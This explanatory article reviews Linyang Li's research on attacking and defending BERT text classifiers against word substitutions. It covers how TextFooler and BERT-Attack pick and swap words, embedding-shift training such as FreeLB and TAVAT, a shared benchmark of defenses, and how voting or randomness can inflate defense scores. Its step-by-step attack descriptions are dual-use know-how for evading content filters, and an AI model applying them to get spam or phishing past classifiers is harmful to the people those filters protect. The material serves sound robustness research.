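# Linyang Li's defenses of text classifiers against word-substitution attacks

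## Why is it hard to protect a text classifier from changed words?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as spam and not spam, or sports news and business news. Modern classifiers learn from labeled examples, and on standard tests they often classify more than 90% of new texts correctly. But someone can often change a classifier's answer by replacing a few words with similar ones, even when a human reader would still choose the original category. Researchers call this a word-substitution attack.

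Linyang Li worked on both attacks and defenses as a doctoral student of Xipeng Qiu at Fudan University in Shanghai. Li was lead author of *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), by Li, Ma and colleagues, which introduced a widely used attack. Three papers on defense were published later. *TAVAT* (2020), which Li wrote with Qiu alone, is about token-aware virtual adversarial training. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), by Zongyi Li, Xu and colleagues, is a benchmark on which Linyang Li was fourth of eight authors. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), by Linyang Li, Song and Qiu, is about rewriting a text before the classifier gets it.

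### How an attack works

Most of the experiments use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is a masked language model, which means it was trained on a very large body of text to fill in hidden words from their context. It first splits a text into words and word pieces and looks up an embedding for each one, a list of numbers (768 in the usual version). Many layers of computation then mix these lists, so that the numbers for "bank" depend on whether "river" is nearby. To make a classifier, engineers add a small output layer and train the whole model further on labeled texts. The classifier scores each category and picks the one with the highest score.

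An attacker needs only those scores, not access to the model's insides. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack of this kind called TextFooler. It deletes each word of the text in turn and ranks the words by how far the score for the correct category drops. Starting with the most important word, it collects the 50 words with the closest embeddings, using a set of embeddings in which synonyms lie near each other and antonyms far apart. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech or that lower a sentence-similarity score too much, then submits the text once with each remaining candidate. If any candidate changes the classifier's answer, the attack ends. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the replacement that lowered the correct category's score most and moves to the next word.

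Much of the attack's effect comes from how it ranks the words to change. On AG News, a test set of short news items in four classes, TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 80.8%.

BERT-Attack ranks words in much the same way, but masks each word instead of deleting it. The main difference is the source of the replacements. Li and colleagues feed the sentence to a second, ordinary BERT and take its K most likely words at each position as candidates. They leave the original word visible, because a BERT given only "I like the" and a blank has no basis for ranking "cat" above "dog". The candidates therefore depend on both the sentence and the original word. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews labeled positive or negative, the attack changed 4.4% of the words on average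 and reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4%. In one review, "i highly recommend it" became "i inordinately recommend it", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative.

The first number in each of these pairs is the clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly. The second is the accuracy under attack, the share still labeled correctly after an attacker has tried to alter each text. Papers about attacks often report a success rate instead, the share of correctly labeled texts that the attacker manages to flip. For example, TextFooler lowers accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%, which is a success rate of 85%.

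### Counting the variants

Suppose a news item has 40 words, about the average for AG News, and an attacker changes exactly 12 of them, with 50 candidates for each. Twelve words is 30% of the item, the most the benchmark allows on AG News. The attacker can choose the 12 positions in C(40,12), or about 5.6 billion, ways and fill them in 50¹², or about 2.4 × 10²⁰, ways. One short news item therefore has about 1.4 × 10³⁰ variants.

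An attacker doesn't need to try every variant. A greedy attacker, who settles each word in turn and never revisits it, tries at most 50 candidates at each of 40 positions. That takes at most 50 × 40 = 2,000 queries, plus about 40 to rank the positions. In practice it takes fewer, and BERT-Attack averaged 213 queries per item on AG News. The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the number of variants grows exponentially with the number of words changed. The attacker also needs to find only one variant that works, while the defender would like all of them to fail.

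The obvious defense is to run an attack on the training texts, give the altered versions their correct labels, and train on those too. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) tried this in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, using TextFooler to attack the whole AG News training set. They got 103,026 altered texts, fewer than one for each of the 120,000 articles, and the procedure took 45 hours, compared with 19 minutes for ordinary training. Li, Song and Qiu name the combinatorial explosion of possible word substitutions as the first obstacle to defending text.

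Retraining a classifier on attacked texts is difficult mainly because the attacker can search again afterward for variants that the retrained model still gets wrong. Seeing only one sample out of 10³⁰ matters less than it seems to, because a classifier can learn from examples to label texts it has never seen. Many of the 10³⁰ variants are also gibberish that an attacker's own filters would reject.

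The benefit of the extra training varies widely between experiments. Alzantot and colleagues, who built an early attack of this kind in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), found that it added no robustness. Jin and colleagues used it to raise accuracy under attack on one-sentence film reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%. Hauser and colleagues found that it cut TextFooler's success rate on AG News from 85% to 56%, but on Yelp customer reviews the rate rose from 90% to 95%.

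A defender who knew the attacker's candidate list could do better. Several defenses use the region defined by the embeddings of a word and its 50 candidates. They train the classifier to give the same answer anywhere in that region or, for some kinds of network, even prove that no combination of listed words changes the answer. But such a proof doesn't cover words outside the list, and the attacker chooses the list. For that reason, Li, Xu and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the list, and they don't let the defenses in their benchmark see it. Li, Song and Qiu take the same position. BERT-Attack generates new candidates for each sentence, so there is no fixed dictionary for a defender to obtain.

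### Training against the worst case

Image classifiers have a similar weakness, and there the standard remedy is adversarial training: training a model on inputs altered to make its error as large as possible within a limit. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), treat it as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

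Here x is an input, y its correct label, f the classifier with adjustable weights θ, and L the loss, which grows as the classifier gets more wrong. The inner problem is to find the shift δ, with norm at most ε, that makes the loss largest. The outer problem is to find the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the training data.

Projected gradient ascent solves the inner problem approximately. It starts with a small random shift to the input, computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the input raises the loss fastest, and takes a step that way. If the step leads outside the bound, the method moves the shift back to the nearest point within it. After a few such steps, training updates the weights as usual, using the shifted input in place of the original. For smooth functions, a classical result called Danskin's theorem guarantees that improving the weights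 at this one bad point also improves the worst case, provided the search really found the maximum.

Adversarial training with small, bounded gradient steps suits images because a picture is already a grid of numbers. Changing every pixel slightly produces another picture that looks the same to a person and that an attacker could submit. A word can be shifted slightly only through its embedding, and the vocabulary is a set of about thirty thousand separate points in a 768-dimensional space. A gradient step from the point for "film" ends at a nearby point that belongs to no word, and the closest real word is usually still "film". An attacker instead replaces "film" with "movie" or "flick", whose embedding may lie well outside the bound.

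Miyato and colleagues brought the technique to text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016). They wrote that a shifted embedding "does not map to any word" and that an attacker presumably can't reach the embeddings, so they offered the method as a way to make classifiers more accurate, not as a defense. Li's papers call this kind of training virtual adversarial training because the altered input matches no real text. Only experiments can show whether it helps against real substitutions.

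### Do the attacks preserve meaning?

All the scores so far rest on the assumption that the attacker's changes leave the correct label the same. If an attacker turns a positive review into a negative one and the classifier labels it negative, the classifier is right, but accuracy under attack counts this as a failure.

The researchers who built the attacks had people check the altered texts. Jin and colleagues had two judges compare 100 altered film-review sentences with the originals, and the average similarity was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues had three annotators label IMDB reviews, and they labeled 91% of the originals and 85% of the altered ones correctly. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that BERT's candidate replacements are sometimes antonyms or unrelated words.

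*Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several attacks and found that the altered texts were often unnatural and did not properly keep their original label. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues questioned the wording of the earlier surveys, because most people will call two long texts "similar" if they differ in only a few words, whatever those words are. They instead asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28. In one example, TextFooler changed the description of a film from "riveting" to "baffling".

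Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's filters until judges did agree on average. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required near-identical sentence scores and added a grammar checker. On IMDB, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. For a classifier with a clean accuracy of 90.9%, this raises accuracy under attack from about 14% to about 78% without any change to the classifier.

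Hauser and colleagues showed crowdworkers single substitutions in context and found that only 24% of TextFooler's and 7% of BERT-Attack's scored above "somewhat agree" for preserving meaning. An attack usually makes several substitutions, and they counted it as valid only if every one passed. If each substitution has a 24% chance of passing, two will both pass about 6% of the time, and three will all pass about 1.4% of the time. By this standard, between 96% and 99% of successful attacks are invalid.

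That seems too strong. The calculation assumes that substitutions are independent, but if the good ones cluster in certain texts, more texts survive than it predicts. Under it, one clumsy word also disqualifies a whole review. For testing a classifier, an altered text only needs to keep its correct label, and three garbled words usually don't change the label of a football report.

However, few of the candidate words appear to be synonyms of the words they replace. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked candidates against WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by sense. Of 30 candidates from the embeddings TextFooler uses, an average of 1.2 were synonyms, and only 0.2 were synonyms in the sense the sentence called for. When BERT proposed the candidates with the original word visible, as in BERT-Attack, the averages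 were 0.7 and 0.1. WordNet is a strict standard, and nobody rated the remaining candidates by hand. Still, the attacks must rely on filters to remove bad candidates, and those filters are weak. Sentence-similarity scores stayed above roughly 0.8 even when Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words with random common ones, and attacks often set their cutoff at around 0.85 or lower.

The stricter attack of Morris and colleagues also doesn't settle how many valid attacks exist, because its 13.9% includes some bad attacks and leaves out some good ones. Its filters let through broken verb forms because the grammar checker misses most of them. When Chiang and Lee corrupted about 4.4 verbs per text, the checker flagged about one error. Hauser and colleagues point out that such high cutoffs also reject substitutions that people accept.

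The largest of these human studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), surveyed 378 people on reviews of up to 50 words, altered by nine attacks, and asked them to label the texts. Participants labeled 88.8% of the original texts correctly, 85.9% of TextFooler's and 71.1% of BERT-Attack's. The drop for TextFooler was not statistically significant, so on short reviews the classifiers it fools are mostly making mistakes that a reader would not make. With BERT-Attack, people also mislabel a good part of the texts counted as classifier mistakes, so accuracy under that attack understates the classifier's quality.

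People often noticed the tampering. They judged 61.5% of TextFooler's texts and 63.9% of BERT-Attack's to be computer-altered, compared with 21.4% of the originals. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A phishing email in strange English may get past the filter but then fool no one who reads it. In a case that Morris and colleagues discuss, people who download a pirated document don't mind that it was altered to get past a filter.

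## How does token-aware virtual adversarial training work, and what did it improve?

Token-aware virtual adversarial training builds on FreeLB ("free large-batch" training), a method Zhu, Cheng and colleagues introduced in *FreeLB* (2019). FreeLB was meant to improve language models' accuracy on ordinary text, not to stop attackers. Adversarial training tends to make image classifiers less accurate on unaltered pictures, by as much as 10% on one standard test set and 15% on another, but earlier experiments had found that it made language models more accurate. Zhu and colleagues wanted to increase this gain with the same amount of computation.

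### From one shift per sentence to one per word

Each step of projected gradient ascent needs a pass forward through the network and a pass back, to find out how the loss changes with the shift. The backward pass also gives the gradient for the model's weights at almost no extra cost. Ordinary adversarial training uses the weight gradient only at the final shift, while FreeLB collects it at every step and updates the weights once at the end:

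$$\delta_t=\Pi_{\|\delta\|_F\le\varepsilon}\Big(\delta_{t-1}+\alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_F}\Big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\tau}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_{t-1}),y\big)$$

X holds the embeddings of a whole sentence, δ is the shift, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the shift, α is the step size and τ is the learning rate. Π is the projection back inside the norm bound ε. The Frobenius norm, marked F, is the square root of the sum of the squares of the shift's entries. The number of steps T is small. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026), which uses FreeLB as a baseline, takes three. Training updates the weights using T differently shifted copies of each text, as if the batch were T times larger, and takes about T times as long.

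Li and Qiu (2020) criticized this procedure on two grounds in *TextAT*, the first version of *TAVAT*. The first was that the shift starts from random noise in every batch, which discards anything the search found about a word such as "terrible" in earlier batches. A long search can make up for a bad start. When Zhu and colleagues searched for the worst shift around a sentence until the loss stopped rising, they reached almost the same loss from 100 random starting points. But three steps may not be enough, and noise is a poor start. In 768 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, with a typical cosine of 1/√768, or about 0.04. A small random shift therefore changes the loss only about 4% as much as a gradient shift of the same length, and it lowers the loss as often as it raises it.

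The other complaint was that FreeLB treats a sentence's embeddings as one long vector and limits only its total shift. Li and Qiu wanted a limit that depends on the individual words. In their example of a two-token sentence (a token is a word or word piece), FreeLB's limit is a circle around the original sentence, and theirs is an ellipse, which allows one token to move farther than the other.

Li and Qiu use "virtual" for shifted embeddings that match no real words, but the term originally referred to labels in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017). That method uses the model's current prediction for an input in place of the correct label, finds the small shift that changes this prediction most, and trains the model to change it less. It can therefore also learn from unlabeled texts. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*,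 this kind of training reduced the IMDB error rate from 7.39% to 5.91% using 50,000 unlabeled reviews. Li and Qiu's method computes every gradient from the correct label, as FreeLB does, so it can't use unlabeled texts.

### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm keeps a table with one stored shift for each token in BERT's vocabulary. The stored shifts start as small random values. For each batch of training texts, the algorithm then does the following:

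1. It looks up the stored shift ηᵢ of each token i in the sentence. It also draws a fresh random shift δ for the sentence as a whole, as FreeLB does.
2. It adds both shifts to the embeddings, runs the classifier, computes the loss from the correct label and adds the weight gradient to a running average.
3. It moves each ηᵢ in the direction that raises the loss. It divides each token's gradient by that gradient's own length, so every token moves the same distance α. For δ, it divides by the length of the whole sentence's gradient, so tokens with larger gradients move farther.
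4. It multiplies each ηᵢ by a scaling index, the length of that token's shift divided by the longest in the sentence:

$$n_i=\frac{\|\eta_i\|}{\max_j\|\eta_j\|}$$

5. If the shifts now exceed ε for the sentence as a whole, it shrinks them until they fit.
6. After T rounds of steps 2 to 5, it writes each ηᵢ back to the table, replacing the old entry, and updates the model's weights once.

Suppose the token shifts in a three-token sentence have lengths 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 after step 3. The indices are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, so step 4 changes the lengths to 0.10, 0.025 and 0.004. The shortest shift goes from a fifth to a twenty-fifth of the longest, because multiplying by the index squares the ratio. If ε is 0.10 and we ignore δ, step 5 shrinks all three by about 3%, to 0.097, 0.024 and 0.004. Without step 4, step 5 would have shrunk them by about 12%, to 0.088, 0.044 and 0.018. Step 4 therefore gives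 tokens with long shifts more of the sentence's overall limit.

Li and Qiu use this scaling because they think less important words should change less. But the index measures importance only indirectly. Every token moves the same distance in step 3, so a token's stored shift becomes long when successive steps point the same way and stays short when they cancel out.

A stored shift can also point the wrong way. In sentiment classification, the shift that makes a positive review look negative is roughly the opposite of the one that makes a negative review look positive. If "film" last appeared in a positive review, its stored shift may make the next negative review containing the word easier to classify until the gradient steps correct the shift. Only an experiment can show whether the table is a better starting point than noise.

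### Accuracy on ordinary language tasks

Most of the experiments use GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. In RTE and MNLI, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. In CoLA, it predicts whether a sentence is grammatical. RTE has 2,500 training examples, CoLA has 8,500, and MNLI has 393,000. Each task has a development set, on which researchers can score a model as often as they like, and a test set whose answers are stored only on the GLUE server. The scores for RTE and MNLI are percentages of correct answers, and the score for CoLA is a correlation multiplied by 100.

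| Task and set | BERT | FreeLB | Token-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, development | 63.5 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| RTE, test | 66.4 | 70.1 | 71.0 |
| CoLA, development | 54.7 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| CoLA, test | 52.1 | 54.5 | 55.9 |
| MNLI, development | 84.5 | 85.3 | 85.7 |
| MNLI, test | 84.6 | 85.7 | 85.2 |

Token-aware training beats ordinary BERT in every row, but its lead over FreeLB is much smaller on the test sets than on the development sets. The lead falls from 4.0 points to 0.9 on RTE and from 3.1 to 1.4 on CoLA, and FreeLB scores higher on the MNLI test sets. The RTE development set has 277 questions, so a lead of 4 points is 11 questions. Scores on it also vary from run to run. Zhu and colleagues trained a larger model five times with different random seeds and found standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.7 points.

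BERT averaged 79.3 across eight GLUE test sets, FreeLB 80.5 and token-aware training 80.9. Token-aware training therefore gained 1.6 points over BERT, 0.4 more than FreeLB did. The abstract of the published version, *Token-Aware Virtual Adversarial Training in Natural Language Understanding* (Li and Qiu, 2021), gives a larger improvement, from 78.3 to 80.9, but the text of the preprint gives BERT's score as 79.3.

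The 78.3 is probably BERT's official GLUE score, which appears in Zhu and colleagues' results. The official score includes the ninth task and averages the two measures for tasks that have them. The 80.9 leaves out the ninth task and counts only the first measure. BERT and FreeLB both scored 65.1 on the ninth task. If token-aware training did too, its official score would be about 79.7, compared with 79.4 for FreeLB and 78.3 for BERT. The improvement over BERT would then be 1.4 points rather than 2.6.

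Li and Qiu also tested the method on named-entity recognition, in which the model labels each word as part of a person's name, a place and so on. A word-level method might have a larger advantage here because the output depends on individual words. On one standard dataset, BERT scored 95.2, FreeLB 94.9 and token-aware training 95.4. On a second, the scores were 87.8, 88.0 and 88.2. Token-aware training scored highest on both, as expected, but the differences are very small.

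### Where the gains come from

In the first version of the paper, Li and Qiu removed each change in turn and measured the effect on the development sets. The full method scored 75.0 on RTE, one point more than in the later version. The score fell to 73.0 when they started the token shifts from noise instead of the stored table, to 72.5 when they kept the table but used FreeLB's sentence-level limit, and to 70.0 with neither change. CoLA showed the same pattern, with 62.0 for the full method, 60.3 without the table, 59.5 without the token-level limit and 57.5 without either. Both changes seem to help by about the same amount, though on RTE each accounts for only a few questions.

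In another experiment, they reused the shifts from the finished table in otherwise plain fine-tuning. RTE accuracy reached 72.0, compared with 63.5 for ordinary BERT. So the stored shifts are useful even without the search that produced them, and the worry that they often point the wrong way does not seem serious on this task.

In a third experiment, more directly relevant to robustness, Li and Qiu shifted only the special markers that BERT adds to every input: one at the front, whose final numbers the classifier uses to choose a category, and one at the end of each sentence. This scored 73.5 on RTE and 61.0 on CoLA. Shifting only the real words scored slightly less, 73.0 and 60.6. A word-substitution attacker can't replace the markers, so a good part of the benefit comes from shifts that such an attacker couldn't make.

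Li and Qiu also found that their method helped more when they trained on 2,000 sentence pairs from MNLI than on the full set. This fits the large improvements on the smaller datasets RTE and CoLA. With few examples, a model can easily fit accidental details of the training texts, and training it to give the same answer at nearby points makes that harder.

### The one test against an attacker

In the only experiment that used real word substitutions, Li and Qiu attacked their IMDB classifier with TextFooler and reported an accuracy under attack of 15.8%, compared with 13.6% for ordinary BERT. But the attack needed 2,093 queries per review instead of 1,134, and it changed 17.3% of the words instead of 6.1%, or about 37 words instead of 13 in a review of average length.

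The figures for ordinary BERT are identical to those Jin and colleagues published for their own classifier, so Li and Qiu seem to have copied them instead of attacking a BERT classifier they had trained themselves. Differences in the classifier, the reviews or the attack settings could therefore explain some of the change. Jin and colleagues used 1,000 reviews, and if Li and Qiu used a different 1,000, a gap of 2.2 points could easily be chance. The increase in changed words is too large to dismiss as chance, but it could still partly reflect different settings.

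The 98.9% clean accuracy that Li and Qiu report for token-aware training in this IMDB test is probably wrong, since another of their tables gives 95.7%. Even 95.7% is high for a BERT model of this size. The same table lists ordinary BERT at 95.0% on IMDB and 90.0% on AG News, while Jin and colleagues measured 92.2% on IMDB and 94.6% on AG News, so the IMDB and AG News columns may have been switched. The discrepancy hardly affects TextFooler's success rate, which is 84% if the clean accuracy was 98.9% and 83% if it was 95.7%, compared with 85% for ordinary BERT.

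An attacker who can change any number of words therefore succeeds about as often as before. The extra changes matter more when their number is limited, for example because a reader would notice 37 odd words. In the later benchmark, Li and colleagues let attackers change at most 10% of the words in IMDB reviews. Under attack, the classifier still labeled 28.2% of reviews correctly with token-aware training and 29.4% with FreeLB.

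The paper is thus mainly evidence that token-aware training improves generalization, meaning accuracy on new, unaltered texts. Later work often uses embedding shifts for similar purposes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Miyato's virtual adversarial training among regularization methods, which discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely, and warns that such methods can be weaker against targeted attacks. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) applied embedding shifts while training only a small share of a model's weights. They found the largest gains with little training data and noisy text, which agrees with Li and Qiu's results on small datasets. Their noise included typos and swapped words, but no attacker searched for the most damaging changes.

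The extra computation remains a drawback. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a logical reasoning competition in which FreeLB and a less computationally demanding way of making predictions consistent led to the same score, 57.53. When the team moved to a larger model, they dropped FreeLB because its repeated passes multiplied the training time.

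## Which defenses hold up when all face the same attacks?

Li and Qiu's 15.8% under TextFooler is hard to judge because the score depends on the attacker's settings as well as the defense. Before 2021, researchers who proposed a defense mostly chose those settings themselves. They took candidate substitutes from different lists, let the attacker change different shares of the words and allowed different numbers of queries. Most tested against very few attacks, and some gave the defender the attacker's own synonyms. Even for undefended BERT on AG News under TextFooler, Jin and colleagues measured 12.5%, while Li and colleagues measured 19.1% in their benchmark. To get comparable numbers, Li and colleagues tested ten published defenses and one of their own on the same BERT model under the same rules.

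### The rules

Each defense faces three attacks, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts. TextBugger can misspell words as well as replace them. The attacker may change at most 30% of the words in a news item, which is about 13 words at the average length of 44, and at most 10% in a film review, which is about 20 words at the average length of 208. The altered text must score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original. The attacker may try at most 50 candidates per word and make at most 50 queries for each word in the text, or 2,200 for an average news item.

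Li and colleagues chose the limit of 50 candidates after finding that a longer list barely lowered undefended BERT's accuracy any further. All three attacks are greedy, and the query limit leaves little room for slower searches that try many combinations of words. Li and colleagues tried two of these slower searches but left them out because they were very slow and weak within the limit. The scores therefore show how well a defense holds up against fairly quick, greedy searches.

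No defense is allowed to use the attacker's synonyms, so defenses that need a synonym list were given one built from a different set of embeddings. The two lists still overlapped considerably. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms.

### The eleven defenses

Two defenses add attacked texts to the training data, and one of them, MixADA, also trains on blends of texts. Four shift embeddings during training: plain projected gradient training (PGD), FreeLB, token-aware training and InfoBERT. InfoBERT also discourages the model from keeping irrelevant detail about the input. DNE and ASCC train on the whole region between a word's embedding and those of its synonyms. SAFER and RanMASK make many random variations of each text, classify them and combine the results. The eleventh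 defense, FreeLB++, is Li and colleagues' own variant of FreeLB. The benchmark has no scores for interval bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on the output layer by layer and depends on the design of the network.

SAFER makes its variations by replacing random words with synonyms from the defender's list. RanMASK hides random words instead, so it needs no list. *RobustMask* (2025) explains, for a similar method, that hiding words is likely to hide some of the attacker's changes, and those left visible are usually too few to fool the classifier. On AG News, the benchmark's version of RanMASK hides 90% of the words and averages the scores of 100 copies, so each answer takes about 100 times as much computation.

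Random hiding also makes it possible to prove that some attacks will fail. With 90% of the words hidden, each copy of a 44-word news item shows about four words. If an attacker changes five words, 61% of all possible copies show none of them, so the attacker can affect at most the other 39%. If the classifier was right on at least 90% of the copies before the attack, it is still right on more than half, and a majority vote gives the correct category whatever the new words are. Seven changed words would affect 51% of the copies, so the proof would no longer work. In tests reported in *MaskPure* (2024), RanMASK at this setting guaranteed the right answer for more than half of the AG News texts against up to five changed words. The benchmark's attackers may change 13, so the guarantee is little help in predicting how RanMASK will do there.

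### The scores

These are the accuracies under TextFooler, in percent, for undefended BERT and five of the defenses:

| Defense | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 19.1 | 10.3 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 29.4 |
| Token-aware training | 31.0 | 28.2 |
| SAFER | 31.8 | 39.5 |
| RanMASK | 37.9 | 22.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 45.3 |

FreeLB++ has the best score on both datasets. Its clean accuracy is also higher than undefended BERT's, at 95.1% versus 94.5% on AG News and 93.2% versus 92.1% on IMDB. RanMASK's clean accuracy on AG News is only 91.7%. But even with FreeLB++, TextFooler makes the classifier mislabel about half of the texts it would otherwise get right.

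Token-aware training does not beat FreeLB here, and the gaps between them are small enough to be due to chance. Its stored shifts and per-token limits seemed to help on small language-understanding tasks but gave no visible extra protection against word substitutions.

The ranking also depends on the attack. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, RanMASK scored 49.5%, token-aware training 45.0%, plain FreeLB 43.9% and FreeLB++ 41.8%. On IMDB, FreeLB++ also led under BERT-Attack, with 39.9%, but SAFER was close at 38.5%. Training on attacked texts did well on AG News, with 38.6% under TextFooler, and poorly on IMDB, with 19.0%. It also had an advantage the other defenses lacked, because the defender has to choose an attack in advance to produce the training texts.

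### Why FreeLB++ does better than FreeLB

FreeLB++ drops FreeLB's norm bound ε and searches for longer. The shift still can't grow without limit, because FreeLB scales every step to the same length, the step size α:

$$\|\delta_t\|\le\|\delta_{t-1}\|+\alpha\le\dots\le\|\delta_0\|+t\alpha$$

The random starting shift δ₀ is small, so after t steps the shift is at most about tα, the number of steps times the step size. The number of steps now limits the size of the shift, as ε did before.

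Li and colleagues tested several values of ε, the bound on the length of the shift, on AG News. When they raised it from 0.01, a typical value in earlier work, to 0.1 and then 1, FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 30.5% to 36.1% and then 45.8%. Removing the bound left accuracy at 45.8%, presumably because the shift never reached a length of 1. Plain PGD training improved even more, from 21.8% to 45.2%, so FreeLB's averaging of gradients over several steps seems to add almost nothing once the shifts are large. Larger shifts didn't help FreeLB against BERT-Attack, where it scored 43.6% with ε at 0.01 and 42.5% with no bound.

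More steps helped only up to a point. Clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps, while accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD. Li and colleagues suggest that longer searches end at embeddings too unlike the original text, and that training on these harms the model. Thirty steps also take roughly ten times the computation of FreeLB with three.

The comparison somewhat favors FreeLB++. Li and colleagues ran the older methods with the settings from the original papers, which for FreeLB and token-aware training suited ordinary accuracy more than defense. Xu, Linyang Li and colleagues later gave all the embedding-shift methods ten steps in *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022). Under TextFooler with the benchmark's limits, token-aware training then reached 43.1% on AG News and 45.8% on IMDB, not far behind FreeLB++ at 47.6% and 48.2%.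 Much of the original gap therefore probably came from the settings.

However, scores from the two papers shouldn't be mixed. Undefended BERT scored 26.9% on IMDB in the later paper and 10.3% in the benchmark, although the stated limits were the same. FreeLB++ beat no defense by 21 points in one paper and 35 in the other.

Xu and colleagues also ran the attacks without the limits. FreeLB++'s accuracy under TextFooler fell from 47.6% to 28.2% on AG News and from 48.2% to 15.8% on IMDB. Some of the additional successful attacks must have garbled the text, but the drop shows how much a good score depends on those limits.

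Their own defense shifts both the model's weights and the embeddings in the direction that raises the loss, in order to find weights that still work well after small changes. On IMDB with the limits, this raised accuracy under TextFooler to 58.4%, and the attack needed 2,523 queries on average, compared with 937 against FreeLB++. On AG News, accuracy reached 50.7%, a gain of only 3 points.

### Two ways to make a defense look stronger

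A defense that classifies many copies of a text can average their category scores, as in the benchmark, or count each copy's top category as a vote. Vote counting hides the score changes that a greedy attacker relies on. If all 100 copies of a news item are classified as "sports", replacing a word may lower the "sports" score of every copy without changing any votes. The attacker then can't tell a useful replacement from a useless one and gives up on the word.

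When Li and colleagues switched SAFER from averaging to voting, its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 78.6%, with the same classifier and the same clean accuracy. With 5% of the words hidden, the switch raised RanMASK's accuracy from 21.5%, hardly better than undefended BERT, to 68.6%. With 90% hidden, accuracy rose only from 37.9% to 47.9%. The classifier's predictions probably disagree more across the copies when most words are missing, so the vote count still gives the attacker useful information.

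Voting may well be useful in a real system because it makes attacks harder. But altered texts that fool the classifier may still exist, and an attacker could find them another way. Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaging when testing whether a defense works.

Randomness can cause a similar problem. *DiffuseDef* (2024) builds on FreeLB++ and removes noise from the model's internal representation of the text. Its accuracy on AG News was between 84.5% and 86.0% under three attacks. The paper says attacks on such defenses take more queries because the internal representation is not deterministic. If the same text can get a different score each time, an attacker comparing two candidates is partly comparing noise. Some of the improvement may therefore come from misleading the search rather than from reducing the mistakes an attack could find.

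Giving a defense the attacker's synonym list also inflates its score. With the list, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER, from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. These gains are as large as the differences between most of the defenses in the benchmark, so sharing the list can make an average defense look like one of the best. FreeLB++, without any list, still scored higher than these three.

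### Why shifted embeddings help against real words

FreeLB++ succeeds without ever training on a replaced word. *PerturbScore* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023), of which Linyang Li was joint first author, looks for an explanation by matching word changes to embedding shifts. The researchers changed words in AG News and IMDB texts, either with TextFooler or at random, and measured how far the classifier's output moved. They then raised ε, the bound on the embedding shift, from zero in steps of 0.01. At each step they searched for the most damaging shift within the bound, stopping when it moved the output about as far as the word change had. This value of ε measures how strong the word change was for that classifier.

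For ordinary BERT, about 80% of TextFooler's changes corresponded to a shift longer than 0.1. A bound of 0.01 is therefore much too small to represent most real attacks, which fits the benchmark's finding that larger bounds help.

But the protection only partly carries over to real words. On AG News, 19% of TextFooler's changes matched a shift longer than 0.3 in ordinary BERT, compared with 63% in a classifier trained with FreeLB. For random word changes, the share rose from 3% to 47%. FreeLB made the classifier more resistant to both shifts and word changes, so a word change can match a longer shift only if resistance to shifts grew more. One would expect this from a method that trains only on shifts.

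Li, Ren and colleagues draw a more favorable conclusion. They trained a second network to predict ε from the text and the changed words. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.95 with the measured values, while counting the changed words gave 0.58 to 0.68. The correlation was higher for FreeLB-trained classifiers than for ordinary ones in three of four comparisons, and the researchers take this as a sign that such training ties word changes and embedding shifts more closely together. The evidence for that is thin, because the correlation rose by 0.03 at most and fell by a similar amount in the fourth comparison.

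*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) adds a theoretical argument. Fu and Wang studied a much simplified transformer, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models. They trained it on shifted embeddings but let the attacker change the inputs instead. They proved an upper limit on the model's error under attack, which falls as the shifts in training get larger. However, the proof covers small numerical changes to the inputs, not word substitutions.

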